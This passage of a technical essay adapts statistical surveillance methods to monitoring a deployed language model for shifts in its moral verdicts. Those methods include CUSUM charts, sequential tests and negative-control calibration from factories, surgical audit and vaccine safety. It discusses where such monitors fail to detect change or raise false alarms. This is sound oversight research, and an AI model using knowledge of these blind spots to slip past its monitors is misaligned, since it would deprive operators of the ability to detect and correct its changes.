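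One detector was a CUSUM on the model's average accuracy over the last 20 turns. Şenol developed its rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The CUSUM detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with one of these two models and 1 of 18 with the other.

Much of this failure comes from the length of the dialogues. Suppose that accuracy starts at p₀ and falls by δ to p₁, and that a test averages n independent answers. The smallest fall it can reliably detect is about

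δ = (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √n,

where z₁ = 1.64 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and z₂ = 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. Starting from 80%, an average of 20 answers can reveal a fall of about 24 points. If the test has to share its 5% over 67 successive checks, the figure rises to 38. The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

The detector's design worsened the results. It needed 20 answers to compute its first average and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Removing this delay afterwards raised detection for Llama-3 to 14 of 18, but 3 of 12 dialogues without a scheduled change then triggered false alarms. The alarm threshold came from GPT-4o-mini and did not suit the other models.

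Unstable scores also made detection harder. The CUSUM results come from dialogues in which the model received a correct summary of the current state at each turn. When it had to work from the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began before a detector could establish a baseline, and in most configurations, no alarm limit on accuracy kept false alarms to 5%. Measures that don't require a correct answer were no better. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated replies became slightly more alike, so a monitor of consistency in wording would have missed the decline.

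A moral monitor that scores long live conversations could face the same instability, because verdicts may change as the conversation grows. Sending each probe in a new conversation avoids this and lets the operator collect as many answers as the budget allows. Pooling also helped in the dialogues. When Şenol combined six dialogues at a time, the CUSUM detected all three schedules of change in both models, with one false alarm among four groups that had no scheduled change. By the formula above, a single test for a fall from 80% to 77% needs about 1,140 independent verdicts. That is far more than one conversation can supply, but an operator sending 200 probes a day would collect them in just under six days.

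## What do factories and hospitals teach about running control charts?

An operator who can collect enough verdicts still has to keep a chart running for years and decide what to do each time it signals. Factories have done this for about a century. Hospitals began much later. Steiner and colleagues date the first CUSUM on surgical results to 1994, in children's heart surgery. According to the *Lancet* article *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (2001), health services and industry still interpreted variation in very different ways.

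### Checking the instrument

Before charting the weight of its parts, a factory tests its scale by weighing one part many times to see how much the readings vary. If much of the variation in the weights comes from the scale, the chart will partly show measurement error rather than differences between parts.

In a model monitor, the instrument is everything between the model's reply and the recorded verdict, including the parser and the judge model. Suppose a judge that used to label every reply correctly begins to mislabel one in twenty, in both directions. If the model condemns an act in 80% of its replies, the recorded rate becomes

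0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%,

although the model has not changed. If the judge has always made this many mistakes, they cause no false alarm, but they shrink a real fall of three points to 2.7, and each probe gives about a quarter less evidence.

### Phase I and Phase II

Next the factory establishes what stable behaviour looks like, a stage called *Phase I*. Engineers collect data while the process runs normally and investigate any point that stands out. If the cause is a worn tool, they replace the tool, drop the point and recalculate the limits. If they find no cause, they keep the point, because deleting every unusual value would make the process look steadier than it is. In *Phase II* they freeze the limits and compare new data with them.

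Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied both phases to births at a hospital in Bristol. They counted babies with a low Apgar score, meaning those in poor condition five minutes after birth. Their Phase I data were 15,055 deliveries from 2001 to 2004, with a rate of 0.44%. They then ran charts on 4,028 deliveries from 2005, separately for first-time mothers and others. The charts gave four alarms for a rise, and the rate for the year was 0.67%. Sibanda and Sibanda had deliberately set low limits, so one or two such alarms would be expected in a year even if nothing had changed at the hospital. The four alarms were therefore a good reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of a decline.

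Too little Phase I data makes the limits unreliable. If an operator sets limits at three standard deviations on a Shewhart chart of daily averages, but estimates the standard deviation from only ten days, the estimate will be at least 20% too low about one time in four and at least 20% too high about one time in six. The table shows how errors of exactly 20% affect the chart. With 200 probes a day, the shift in the last column is roughly a fall from 80% to 77%.

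| Estimated standard deviation | Limits, in true standard deviations | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 2.4 | 61 | 12 |
| Correct | 3.0 | 370 | 44 |
| 20% too high | 3.6 | 3,100 | 215 |

The chart in the last row would be easy to trust because it almost never raises a false alarm. A hundred days of data reduce the typical error in the estimated standard deviation to 7%, but the interval between false alarms could still be anywhere from about 190 to 760 days. Calculating the standard deviation from the rate of "wrong" verdicts would avoid this error but leave out differences between servers, which only data from many days can reveal.

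Few operators will wait a hundred days to start monitoring. They can begin with provisional limits while a stored copy of the approved model keeps answering the same probes, then set the final limits from the copy's answers. If they used the deployed model's answers instead, the baseline would include any early shift.

Steiner and colleagues show how to check whether an uncertain baseline affects a conclusion. From their Phase I data, 2,218 heart operations from 1992 and 1993, they drew 1,000 random samples of the same size with replacement. They re-estimated the baseline from each sample and reran the later charts. The trainee surgeons' chart never crossed its limit for worse results, even with unfavourable baselines. One experienced surgeon's chart crossed that limit briefly in 1995, with the least favourable baselines. An operator can resample calibration answers in the same way, and should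 trust an alarm less if it occurs with only some of the resampled baselines.

### Extra rules bring extra false alarms

Factories often add *run rules* to a Shewhart chart, such as an alarm when eight averages in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. On a stable process, this rule alone gives a false alarm every 255 days on average (2⁸ − 1), and the three-standard-deviation limits alone give one every 370 days. Together they give one every 153 days.

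In return, the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation in 15 days instead of 44. But the CUSUM in the earlier comparison needed only 10 days, with a false alarm every 465 days. A CUSUM already accumulates the evidence from a long run of low values, so adding run rules to it would mostly add false alarms.

Choosing a rule after seeing the data is worse. In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants because of concern about deaths, and newspapers reported 80% mortality in the last ten cases. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven rules to all 371 transplants in the programme, using an expected death rate of 15%. At the end of the series, three of the seven rules indicated too many deaths.

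The chance of a false alarm somewhere in the series also depended on the rule: 0.2% for eight deaths in any ten operations, 2.3% for five deaths in a row, and 28% for a repeated test of whether mortality exceeded 20%. Poloniecki and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate a false positive rate when the decision to test and the choice of test come after the bad results. The operator of a model monitor should therefore write down the topics, rules and limits before monitoring starts. If someone later notices an odd pattern that no rule covers, they should collect new answers and test those.

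### Adjusting for harder cases

A surgeon who takes the most difficult patients will lose more of them, however good the surgery. The chart that Steiner and colleagues designed allows for this by scoring each operation against that patient's own expected risk of death, p. If the aim is to detect a rise in the odds of death by a factor R, the scores are

- for a death, ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
- for a survival, ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)].

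They used R = 2. For a patient in the lowest risk group, p was 2.5%, so a death scores ln(2/1.025) = +0.67 and a survival scores only −0.02. For a much sicker patient with p at about 54%, a death scores +0.26 and a survival scores ln(1/1.54) = −0.43. The low-risk patient's death therefore counts about two and a half times as much as the sicker patient's.

This adjustment removed two signals that unadjusted CUSUM charts had given. Trainee surgeons had a mortality rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% for the whole centre, and one chart signalled in 1995 that they were doing unusually well. But the trainees had easier cases, and when an operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's. The other chart, for one experienced surgeon, signalled too many deaths in late 1994.

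A model monitor can count "not wrong" verdicts in place of deaths, with p as the rate at which the approved model gives that verdict on the same dilemma. A fall in "wrong" verdicts from 80% to 77% multiplies the odds of "not wrong" by R = 1.195.

| Approved model says "not wrong" | Score for "not wrong" | Score for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | +0.085 | −0.093 |
| 20% of the time | +0.140 | −0.038 |
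| 1% of the time | +0.176 | −0.002 |

The middle row gives the ordinary CUSUM scores for this shift. With a separate p for each dilemma, the operator can use difficult dilemmas more often in some weeks without making the model look more lenient. But the scores assume that an update changes the odds by the same factor on every dilemma.

The same method could help with live traffic. When users ask more about acts that the model rarely condemns, those conversations have a high p, so the extra "not wrong" verdicts no longer push the chart towards an alarm. But p is hard to estimate for questions that nobody has asked before. Sibanda and Sibanda abandoned risk adjustment for a similar reason. Their model of which babies were at risk fitted poorly, so they used separate charts for the two groups of mothers instead. They also warn that risk models go out of date as medical practice changes.

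People can also manipulate the adjustment. The risk score that Steiner and colleagues used leaves out lung disease and how hard a patient's arteries are to operate on, partly because surgeons who judged these themselves could exaggerate the risk and then appear to do better than expected. For a model monitor, p should depend only on things the monitored model cannot influence, such as the topic and language of a user's first message. If the operator adjusted for reply length, an update that made replies both shorter and more lenient could look like a change in the questions.

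Many surgeons prefer a simpler display, the running total of expected minus observed deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that it lacks CUSUM's floor at zero, so a good record builds up credit that delays the signal when results worsen. In simulations with an expected death rate of 10%, six patients in a row died just before the hundredth. Every CUSUM was then over its limit, but only 32% of the running totals were. They recommend showing surgeons the running total and using a CUSUM in the background to trigger the signal. For one false alarm in about 1,300 patients, the CUSUM needed a limit of 2.9 at a baseline mortality of 5% and 1.7 at 1%, so an operator cannot copy a limit from one topic to another.

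### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals led statisticians to ask how early a chart could have given warning. One concerned deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The other concerned Harold Shipman, a general practitioner who murdered at least 215 of his patients, most of them older women, before his arrest in 1998.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) reanalysed the records of Bristol infants who had heart surgery between 1984 and 1995, and of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. The test adds up log-likelihood scores until the total crosses an upper boundary, which favours too many deaths, or a lower one, which favours the expected number. The designer sets the boundaries from the acceptable error rates. For example, if each kind of error may occur 1% of the time, the upper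 boundary is about ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6.

With "reasonable boundaries", the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. The same test would have raised an alarm about Shipman in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group, so that choice could delay the alarm by twelve years.

All of this was done in hindsight, by analysts who already knew which doctor and which hospital to examine. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) write that Shipman was detectable at the end of 1985 "only theoretically", because nobody had data on the death rates of individual GPs.

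A pilot study came closer to real monitoring, although it too used old records. Researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts for 1,009 GPs on deaths between 1993 and 1999. Twelve GPs, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their results. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, Shipman's chart would have signalled about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. At the same rate, charts for all of the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have flagged about 320 doctors for investigation.

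*Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (2008) tested CUSUM charts in simulations. Over three years, the charts reliably detected more than half of murderous GPs only among GPs who killed ten patients a year, and they also generated multiple false alarms (more than 15%). The paper describes such monitoring as a backstop at best and recommends reforming death certification and the coroner system. For a deployed model, the equivalent of those reforms is controlling who can change the weights and the system prompt.

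### Alarms from English hospitals

Imperial College has run a monitoring system for English hospitals since 2007. Every month the system updates CUSUM charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, so the more than 16,000 charts together produce about 16 false alarms a year. The system was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where a public inquiry later examined severe failings in care.

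*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial College London sent 654 of them to hospital trusts by letter and withheld the rest, mainly because those involved very few deaths or repeated a recent alert. The letters typically went out 15 weeks after the chart crossed its limit.

The researchers then examined 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013 that the national regulator had asked trusts to investigate. Trusts found care that they could improve in 69% of these alerts and errors in how they had coded patients' conditions in 50%. In 25%, they thought that failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes. The 69% is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because reviewers might also find something to improve if they read two dozen sets of notes from a ward with no alert. Trusts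 with repeated alerts for the same condition reported care problems less often than those with a single alert (52% against 75%), so a recurring alarm may also mean that the baseline is wrong.

Death rates fell after alerts, but much of the fall came too early for the letters to hospitals to have caused it. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) followed 172 alerts. The risk of death, relative to the expected risk for those patients, rose by 5% a month in the year before an alert and dropped by 61% over the nine months after it. A model that allowed hospitals no time to respond still showed an immediate drop of 38%. Deaths were 89% above the expected number in the last three months before an alert, but only 29% above it in the next three months, before most letters had arrived.

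Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves. Another explanation is *regression to the mean*. An alarm goes off when results look unusually bad, partly through bad luck, and the bad luck seldom lasts. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could have produced up to 49 of the 255 alerts over the period, and chance can also make a real problem look worse than it is.

The same thing would happen with a model. Suppose a CUSUM tuned to a fall from 80% to 77% climbs from zero to its limit of 5.6 over 1,500 probes. The scores can add up to 5.6 only if about 76.4% of those verdicts were "wrong", whether or not the model has changed. If the alarm is false and the operator rolls back the latest update, the rate will return to about 80%, and the rollback will appear to have worked.

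The number of alarms also depends on how an alarm is defined. Spiegelhalter (2013) showed that one national mortality indicator marked 20% of trusts as high outliers under one definition and 8% under another. As head of the statistical team for the Bristol inquiry, he had called the difference between observed and expected deaths "excess deaths", and he came to regret the term because people easily read it as "needless deaths". A notice that a model's "values have been corrupted" would invite the same mistake when the chart has shown only that the model's answers changed.

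### What to do after an alarm

The operator first saves the replies and settings, then checks how the replies were measured. Sibanda and Sibanda advise starting every investigation by checking the accuracy of the data, and coding errors were behind many of the alerts in England. For a model, this means checking whether the judge or parser has changed, whether refusals and unreadable replies have increased, and whether the negative controls have also moved. Reading a sample of the replies takes an hour and may be enough to explain the alert.

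If the measurements prove sound, the operator estimates when the change began. The last time the CUSUM stood at zero is the best single guess, but other dates may be almost as likely. To find them, the operator adds up the scores from each possible starting date to the alarm. The range of dates whose totals are within 3.7 of the highest total contains the true date about 95% of the time, if the shift is the size the chart assumes. For a fall from 80% to 77% at 200 probes a day, this range is typically about two weeks wide. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* describes a Bayesian method for the same task, with simulations based on the heart operations that Steiner and colleagues used.

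The operator then repeats the measurement with fresh probes, leaving out every answer that contributed to the alarm. With a well-known baseline, about 2,400 new answers detect a fall from 80% to 77% nine times out of ten, with a 1% chance of a false positive. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of a real change by 90. If half of all alarms are false, only about one in 90 of those that pass this test is due to chance. Some of the fresh probes should be the reserved dilemmas from outside the battery, and the operator should analyse these separately. A negative result is less conclusive, because the change may have ended before the retest. The neutral spell that Vasilyev found in Claude Opus 5 lasted only five days.

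The operator next compares the deployed model with the stored copy of the approved model. If only the deployed model has shifted, the operator checks the update log for the estimated period. A matching date is weak evidence, because if engineers change something every week, a two-week range will contain about two entries even if neither had any effect. The operator can test each entry by undoing that change on a separate copy and running the battery again. If no entry explains the shift, someone may have made an unauthorized change, and the security team should take over.

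Steiner and colleagues recommend that whoever examines the deaths behind a signal be clinically informed but independent. For a model, that person should understand how it works but should not have made or approved the suspected update. In the English cases where investigators reviewed patients' notes, the investigation typically took a year. An operator with a stored model could finish the investigation in a few days. If the topic is serious, the operator could switch users back to the approved version in the meantime.

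The operator may finally decide to repair the monitor, reverse the change, or accept it through the normal approval process. If the operator reverses the change and the chart recovers, that is poor evidence that reversal was the right remedy, because the readings might have recovered anyway through regression to the mean. Comparing the two versions directly on the same fresh probes gives much better evidence.

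## What does drug and vaccine surveillance teach about false signals?

Many false alarms in drug and vaccine surveillance come from *systematic error* rather than chance. If vaccinated people are older than unvaccinated people, or see doctors more often, a comparison of the two groups will show more illness among the vaccinated even when the vaccine is harmless. More data makes the error look more convincing, because the estimate becomes more precise but stays wrong. Systematic error can also cause false alarms in a monitor of moral verdicts.

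### Complaints and scheduled checks

In *passive surveillance*, a regulator waits for doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) works this way. In *active surveillance*, researchers follow a defined population and count the people vaccinated and the illnesses that followed, whether or not anyone suspected a link.

Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, list the weaknesses of voluntary reports. Some cases go unreported, others are reported twice, and media coverage of a suspected reaction prompts more reports. The reports also leave out everyone who took the drug and stayed well, so there is no denominator for calculating a risk.

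Analysts instead compare the share of each product's reports that mention an illness. The *reporting odds ratio* is the odds that a report about one product mentions the illness, divided by the same odds for other products. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* applied this ratio to 21 years of VAERS data. The ratios for this rare disorder, in which the immune system damages the nerves, were 3.0 and 6.8 for two vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus. Such ratios can suggest a hypothesis but don't estimate risk. In this case, the hypothesis of a raised risk is consistent with an analysis that found about seven to nine extra cases per million doses.

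User complaints about a chatbot have the same weaknesses. Suppose 6% of complaints about an updated model concern its moral answers, compared with 3% for other models, which gives a reporting odds ratio of about 2.1. If the company then makes the model faster and all other complaints about it fall by half, the ratio doubles even though the moral answers have not changed. With scheduled probes, the operator knows how many questions it asked and has every answer.

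Complaints can still reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes the case of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that US infants began receiving in late 1998. By July 1999, VAERS reports suggested that it could cause intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Formal studies then found that the risk was more than 20 times higher 3 to 14 days after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine left the market. It was likewise users who noticed the Grok incidents of 2025.

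Active surveillance can also help ease concern over a false alarm. In 2005, VAERS received a small cluster of Guillain–Barré reports after the launch of Menactra, a meningitis vaccine. An active system that had monitored Menactra since its release showed no increase in Guillain–Barré cases. The numbers were too small to prove that the vaccine was safe, but they were reassuring enough for vaccination to continue.

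### Early surprises in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

That active system was the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started in 1990 with four health maintenance organizations. It grew to ten organizations, with more than nine million members at any one time. Since 2005 it has run "rapid cycle analysis", in which each site sends a few simple counts every week. Davis, who helped develop the method, warns that researchers always want to add more variables when a signal appears, and that this can eventually crowd out routine monitoring.

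The developers first tried the method on old data. They expected a newer, acellular vaccine against whooping cough to cause fewer seizures than the whole-cell vaccine it had replaced, but the data showed the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years, which can reverse a comparison. For example, if the true rate fell from 10 to 6 seizures per 100,000 doses while the share that clinics recorded rose from 50% to 90%, the recorded rate would rise from 5 to 5.4. Once the team adjusted for the trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer. A model monitor could give a false signal in the same way if its parser began to recover replies it used to discard.

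The team was also surprised that the result depended on the size of the increase the test was set to detect. They began with the sequential probability ratio test, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied to Shipman's patients and which requires the analyst to name a specific increase in risk. Davis recalls that for one new childhood vaccine, the version set for a doubled risk signalled a danger, while the version set for a 20% rise indicated no increase.

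The explanation that Davis gives fits the reverse case, which is easy to reproduce. If a harmless vaccine would lead to μ cases and c cases occur, the score for a relative risk of r is

c ln r − (r − 1)μ.

If analysts expect 100 cases and find 120, a test tuned to a 20% rise scores +1.9, which is mild evidence of harm. A test tuned to a doubling scores −16.8, which looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. The second score is so low because the test compares only "no increase" with a doubling, and the data fit "no increase" far better. A CUSUM tuned to a fall from 80% to 70% has the same weakness when the real fall is to 77%.

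Under this formula, the result Davis describes could not come from a single set of counts, because the score for a doubling is positive only when cases exceed expectations by at least 44%, and the score for a 20% rise is then positive too. But the doubling test could have signalled after a handful of cases, and the excess could have faded before the other test reached a conclusion. Either way, two teams could have drawn opposite conclusions about the same vaccine because they had chosen in advance to test for different increases.

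### How MaxSPRT works

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, removed this choice by estimating the relative risk from the data. The best-fitting value is c/μ, and putting it into the score gives

LLR = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

In the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, the statistic is zero when there are no more cases than expected. The analyst fixes the length of surveillance in advance, as the number of cases expected by the end if the vaccine is harmless.

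*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) calculates exact limits for the statistic. If surveillance ends at ten expected cases, a limit of 3.468 keeps the chance of any false signal over the whole period at 5%.

| Expected cases so far | Observed cases | LLR | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.59 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 3.77 | Yes |
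| 10 | 19 | 3.20 | No |
| 10 | 20 | 3.86 | Yes |

A single test at the end would need only 16 cases to signal. MaxSPRT has a higher limit, but it can signal at any time. Kulldorff and Silva argue that this trade-off suits vaccine safety, because a longer study costs little while a late warning exposes many people outside the study to harm. The same reasoning applies to monitoring a widely used model.

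A single case can trigger the test if it occurs when analysts expect fewer than about 0.012 cases. Requiring at least three cases before any signal lowers the limit to 3.064. If the risk has doubled, this requirement raises the chance of detection from 69% to 73%, and signals come slightly earlier on average.

For monitoring a model, MaxSPRT is best suited to settled dilemmas, because exceptions to the usual verdict are rare. Suppose the approved model fails to condemn torture in 0.1% of replies, so we would expect ten exceptions in 10,000 probes. If the rate rises tenfold to 1%, MaxSPRT signals after 270 probes on average.

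This assumes that the operator knows the 0.1% rate exactly. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) prefer a version that allows for an uncertain background rate unless the historical group is at least five times as large as the group under surveillance. For 10,000 probes, the historical group would need at least 50,000 calibration answers. Unlike anytime-valid tests, MaxSPRT also needs a planned end, so it suits a trial period after an update better than indefinite monitoring.

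### When earlier data change

*Alpha spending* means dividing the permitted chance of a false signal, called alpha, among repeated checks of the data. If alpha is 5% and there are two checks, an analyst might allow 2.5% for each. The calculation assumes that data from earlier checks stay the same, but medical records change as doctors revise diagnoses and auditors remove mistaken entries.

Silva and Maro give an example with four cases at the first check. If the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the four weeks after vaccination rather than in a later comparison period. The plan allows a signal only if all four fall in those first weeks, which has a 1.2% chance. If all four do, but someone later finds that one belongs in the comparison period, the result becomes three out of four. The chance of at least three is 11%, more than twice the false-signal chance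 allowed for the whole study.

One solution is to decide beforehand how many misclassified cases the study should tolerate, and to raise the signaling limits to allow for them. In simulations with two equally likely periods, a net three misclassified cases raised the rate of false signals from 5% to 18%. Planning for three such errors lowered it to 4%. But when no errors occurred, planning for three increased the average number of cases needed to detect a doubled risk from 53 to 78.

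If the operator fixes a parser or rescores a model's stored replies with a corrected judge, some of the verdicts behind earlier checks will change even though the replies have not. In a sample of 2,000 verdicts, a shift of three percentage points is 60 verdicts, so relabelling a net 20 in one direction would produce a third of that shift. Silva and Maro suggest extracting the same test dataset at every refresh and counting what has changed. Rescoring fixed anchors, as Li did to check judge models, would serve the same purpose for a model monitor.

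Model monitors avoid the long wait for records that vaccine surveillance can involve. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) had to estimate how many cases were still missing at each monthly check, because insurance claims can take three to six months or more to become available (*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*).

### Ninety-three conditions that a vaccine should not cause

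MaxSPRT and alpha spending control the errors that come from checking repeatedly, but not those that come from a biased comparison. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) measured both problems using American health records of vaccination against pandemic H1N1 flu in 2009–10. The study used 93 negative controls, conditions that nobody believes the vaccine causes, such as a bruised toe or hepatitis C. Any signal for one of them was presumably false.

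They used two study designs. The *historical comparison* compared the rate of each condition in the 28 days after vaccination with the rate in the 28 days after an ordinary outpatient visit a year earlier, adjusting for age and sex. The *self-controlled case series* compared the 28 days after vaccination with the rest of the season for the same people, adjusting for age and season. It left out the 30 days before vaccination because people tend to be healthier than usual just before they get a vaccine.

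A negative control has a true effect of zero, so its estimate is systematic error plus sampling noise. Schuemie and colleagues assumed that the systematic errors, on a logarithmic scale, are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ. They estimated m and σ from all the controls together, allowing for the sampling noise in each estimate. The historical comparison had large, variable systematic errors that tended to exaggerate the risk, while the self-controlled design had almost none.

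They then used the fitted distribution to set a new limit for MaxSPRT, a step called *empirical calibration*:

1. Simulate a harmless vaccine. At each monthly check, draw a systematic error τ from the fitted distribution and multiply the expected number of cases by e^τ.
2. Draw a random number of cases with that average, add it to the running total, and calculate the MaxSPRT statistic.
3. Record the highest value that the statistic reaches over all the checks.
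4. Repeat this many times, and set the limit at the value that no more than 5% of the simulated vaccines exceed.

These steps apply to the historical comparison. The self-controlled design uses the same idea, but there the error shifts the odds that a case falls in the weeks after vaccination. The limit can change every month as more data on the controls arrive.

The table shows the share of negative controls that gave a false signal over nine monthly checks. The target was 5%, and the calibration for each control used only the other controls.

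| Correction | Historical comparison | Self-controlled design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated testing only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Systematic error only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the historical comparison, correcting for systematic error lowered the false signal rate by 17 percentage points, and correcting for repeated testing lowered it by 10. The final rate of 5.4% is five of 93 controls, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. Simulations supported the ranking of the two corrections, and also showed that calibration often makes real harms harder to detect. The self-controlled design did about as well with no correction as the historical comparison did with both, so choosing a better comparison can help as much as correcting the results statistically.

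### Calibrating a moral monitor

An operator could calibrate a moral monitor in the same way, using non-moral questions whose answers should not change. Suppose there are 50 sets of such questions, each matching a moral topic in size, format and baseline rates. On an unchanged model, server differences and other disturbances make the sets' averages vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, in addition to sampling noise. Now suppose the rate of "wrong" verdicts on one moral topic falls from 80% to 77%.

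With 10,000 new verdicts and a well-known baseline, the sampling error is 0.4 points, so an ordinary test would put the fall at 7.5 standard errors. The calibrated figure is

3 / √(1.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.9,

which is only borderline evidence. Even unlimited verdicts would raise it no higher than 2.0, because more probes do not reduce the 1.5 points. To do better, the operator has to improve the comparison, for instance by sending the same probes on the same day to a stored copy of the approved model. Disturbances that affect both versions would then cancel, much as a person's permanent characteristics cancel in the self-controlled design.

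Vaccine studies can use a bruised toe as a negative control because a vaccine cannot plausibly cause one. A model's non-moral answers are a less reliable control, since a broad change in the model can shift them along with its moral answers. Calibration would then treat the shift in non-moral answers as measurement error and raise the alarm limit, hiding part of a real change.

The operator can avoid this by estimating the errors from null tests on the stored copy, where the moral probes can serve as controls. But these tests miss errors that arise only with the updated model, such as parsing errors caused by a change in how it formats answers. The operator still needs to ask the deployed model control questions to detect those.

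Calibration also assumes that the error in the comparison of interest comes from the same distribution as the errors in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", but consider it a smaller one than assuming no error at all.

A single negative control cannot show how much errors vary. Jeong and colleagues used just one, colonic diverticulitis, in a study of more than 43 million vaccinated people, and found no signal for it. They did find a signal for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA vaccines. They did the analysis afterwards, but monitoring at the time would have detected this signal on 30 September 2021, more than five months before the Korean authorities recognized the link.

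Jeong and colleagues caution that reports from abroad may have made Korean doctors more willing to diagnose myocarditis, which would exaggerate the signal. A comparison with diverticulitis could not have revealed this bias, because diverticulitis wasn't in the news. So publicity can also distort active surveillance by influencing the people who label the cases. If humans score a model's replies, they should not know which version wrote them.

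### A signal that held and one that faded

In 2005, US doctors began giving children a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox), known as MMRV. Rapid cycle analysis found an increase in seizures, nearly all due to fever, which peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Davis writes that an increase was unsurprising because the older vaccine, which didn't cover varicella, also raised the risk.

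The informative comparison was with children who received that older vaccine and a separate varicella vaccine. Children who received the combined vaccine had about twice the risk of seizures (relative risk 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), and further analyses confirmed this. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC, changed its recommendations, and the CDC advised separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless parents preferred the combination.

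The signal for the shingles vaccine Shingrix was much less stable. In *Active Postlicensure Safety Surveillance for Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*, Nelson, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023) monitored ten conditions in the Datalink every month and compared the rates with those in people given an older shingles vaccine. At the second check they had three cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome against 0.6 expected, a relative risk of 5.25, which was enough for a signal. By the end of 2019, after almost 650,000 doses, there were six cases against 4.8 expected, and the relative risk had fallen to 1.24. Doctors who read the six patients' records confirmed only three cases. In the other three, symptoms had started before vaccination.

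The fading is weak evidence that there was no risk, even though it makes the signal look like a false alarm. After the early signal, the CDC had consulted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agencies examined a much larger group, people aged 65 and over on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. ACIP's *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS) following Recombinant Zoster Vaccine (RZV)* (2021) reports that the rate of GBS in the six weeks after vaccination was 2.84 times the rate in a later control period for the same people. After first doses alone, it was 7.72 times as high, and after second doses there was no increase.

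The Medicare study covered 3.7 million doses and estimated about three excess cases per million. The FDA (2021) concluded that the evidence was insufficient to establish causation, but required a warning in the vaccine's prescribing information. It judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

If the added risk had been three cases per million doses, Nelson and colleagues would have expected only about two extra cases in the Datalink. They counted six cases, between the five expected with no added risk and the seven expected with it, so their study could hardly have distinguished the two possibilities. Likewise, before concluding from a negative repeat test that a model has not shifted, the operator of a model monitor should calculate the smallest shift the test could detect.

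Studies often omit such follow-up. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 studies that used rapid cycle analysis between 2018 and 2024. Only six went on from detection to a fuller evaluation. About 78% of the 18 used historical comparisons, the kind of design that produced many false signals in the H1N1 data.

Gandhi and colleagues, who work at the vaccine maker Pfizer, add that the first people to receive a vaccine tend to be at higher risk of illness, which can produce early signals that later fade. The first users of an updated model may also differ from later ones, which could distort monitoring based on live conversations but not monitoring based on fixed probes.

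### Side effects do not react to surveillance

A model operator can put the same question to two versions of a model thousands of times without earlier trials affecting later ones. This is impossible in medicine, because giving one child two vaccines doesn't show what would have happened with each alone. However, the self-controlled design depends on knowing when each person was vaccinated, and the date of a silent update is unknown.

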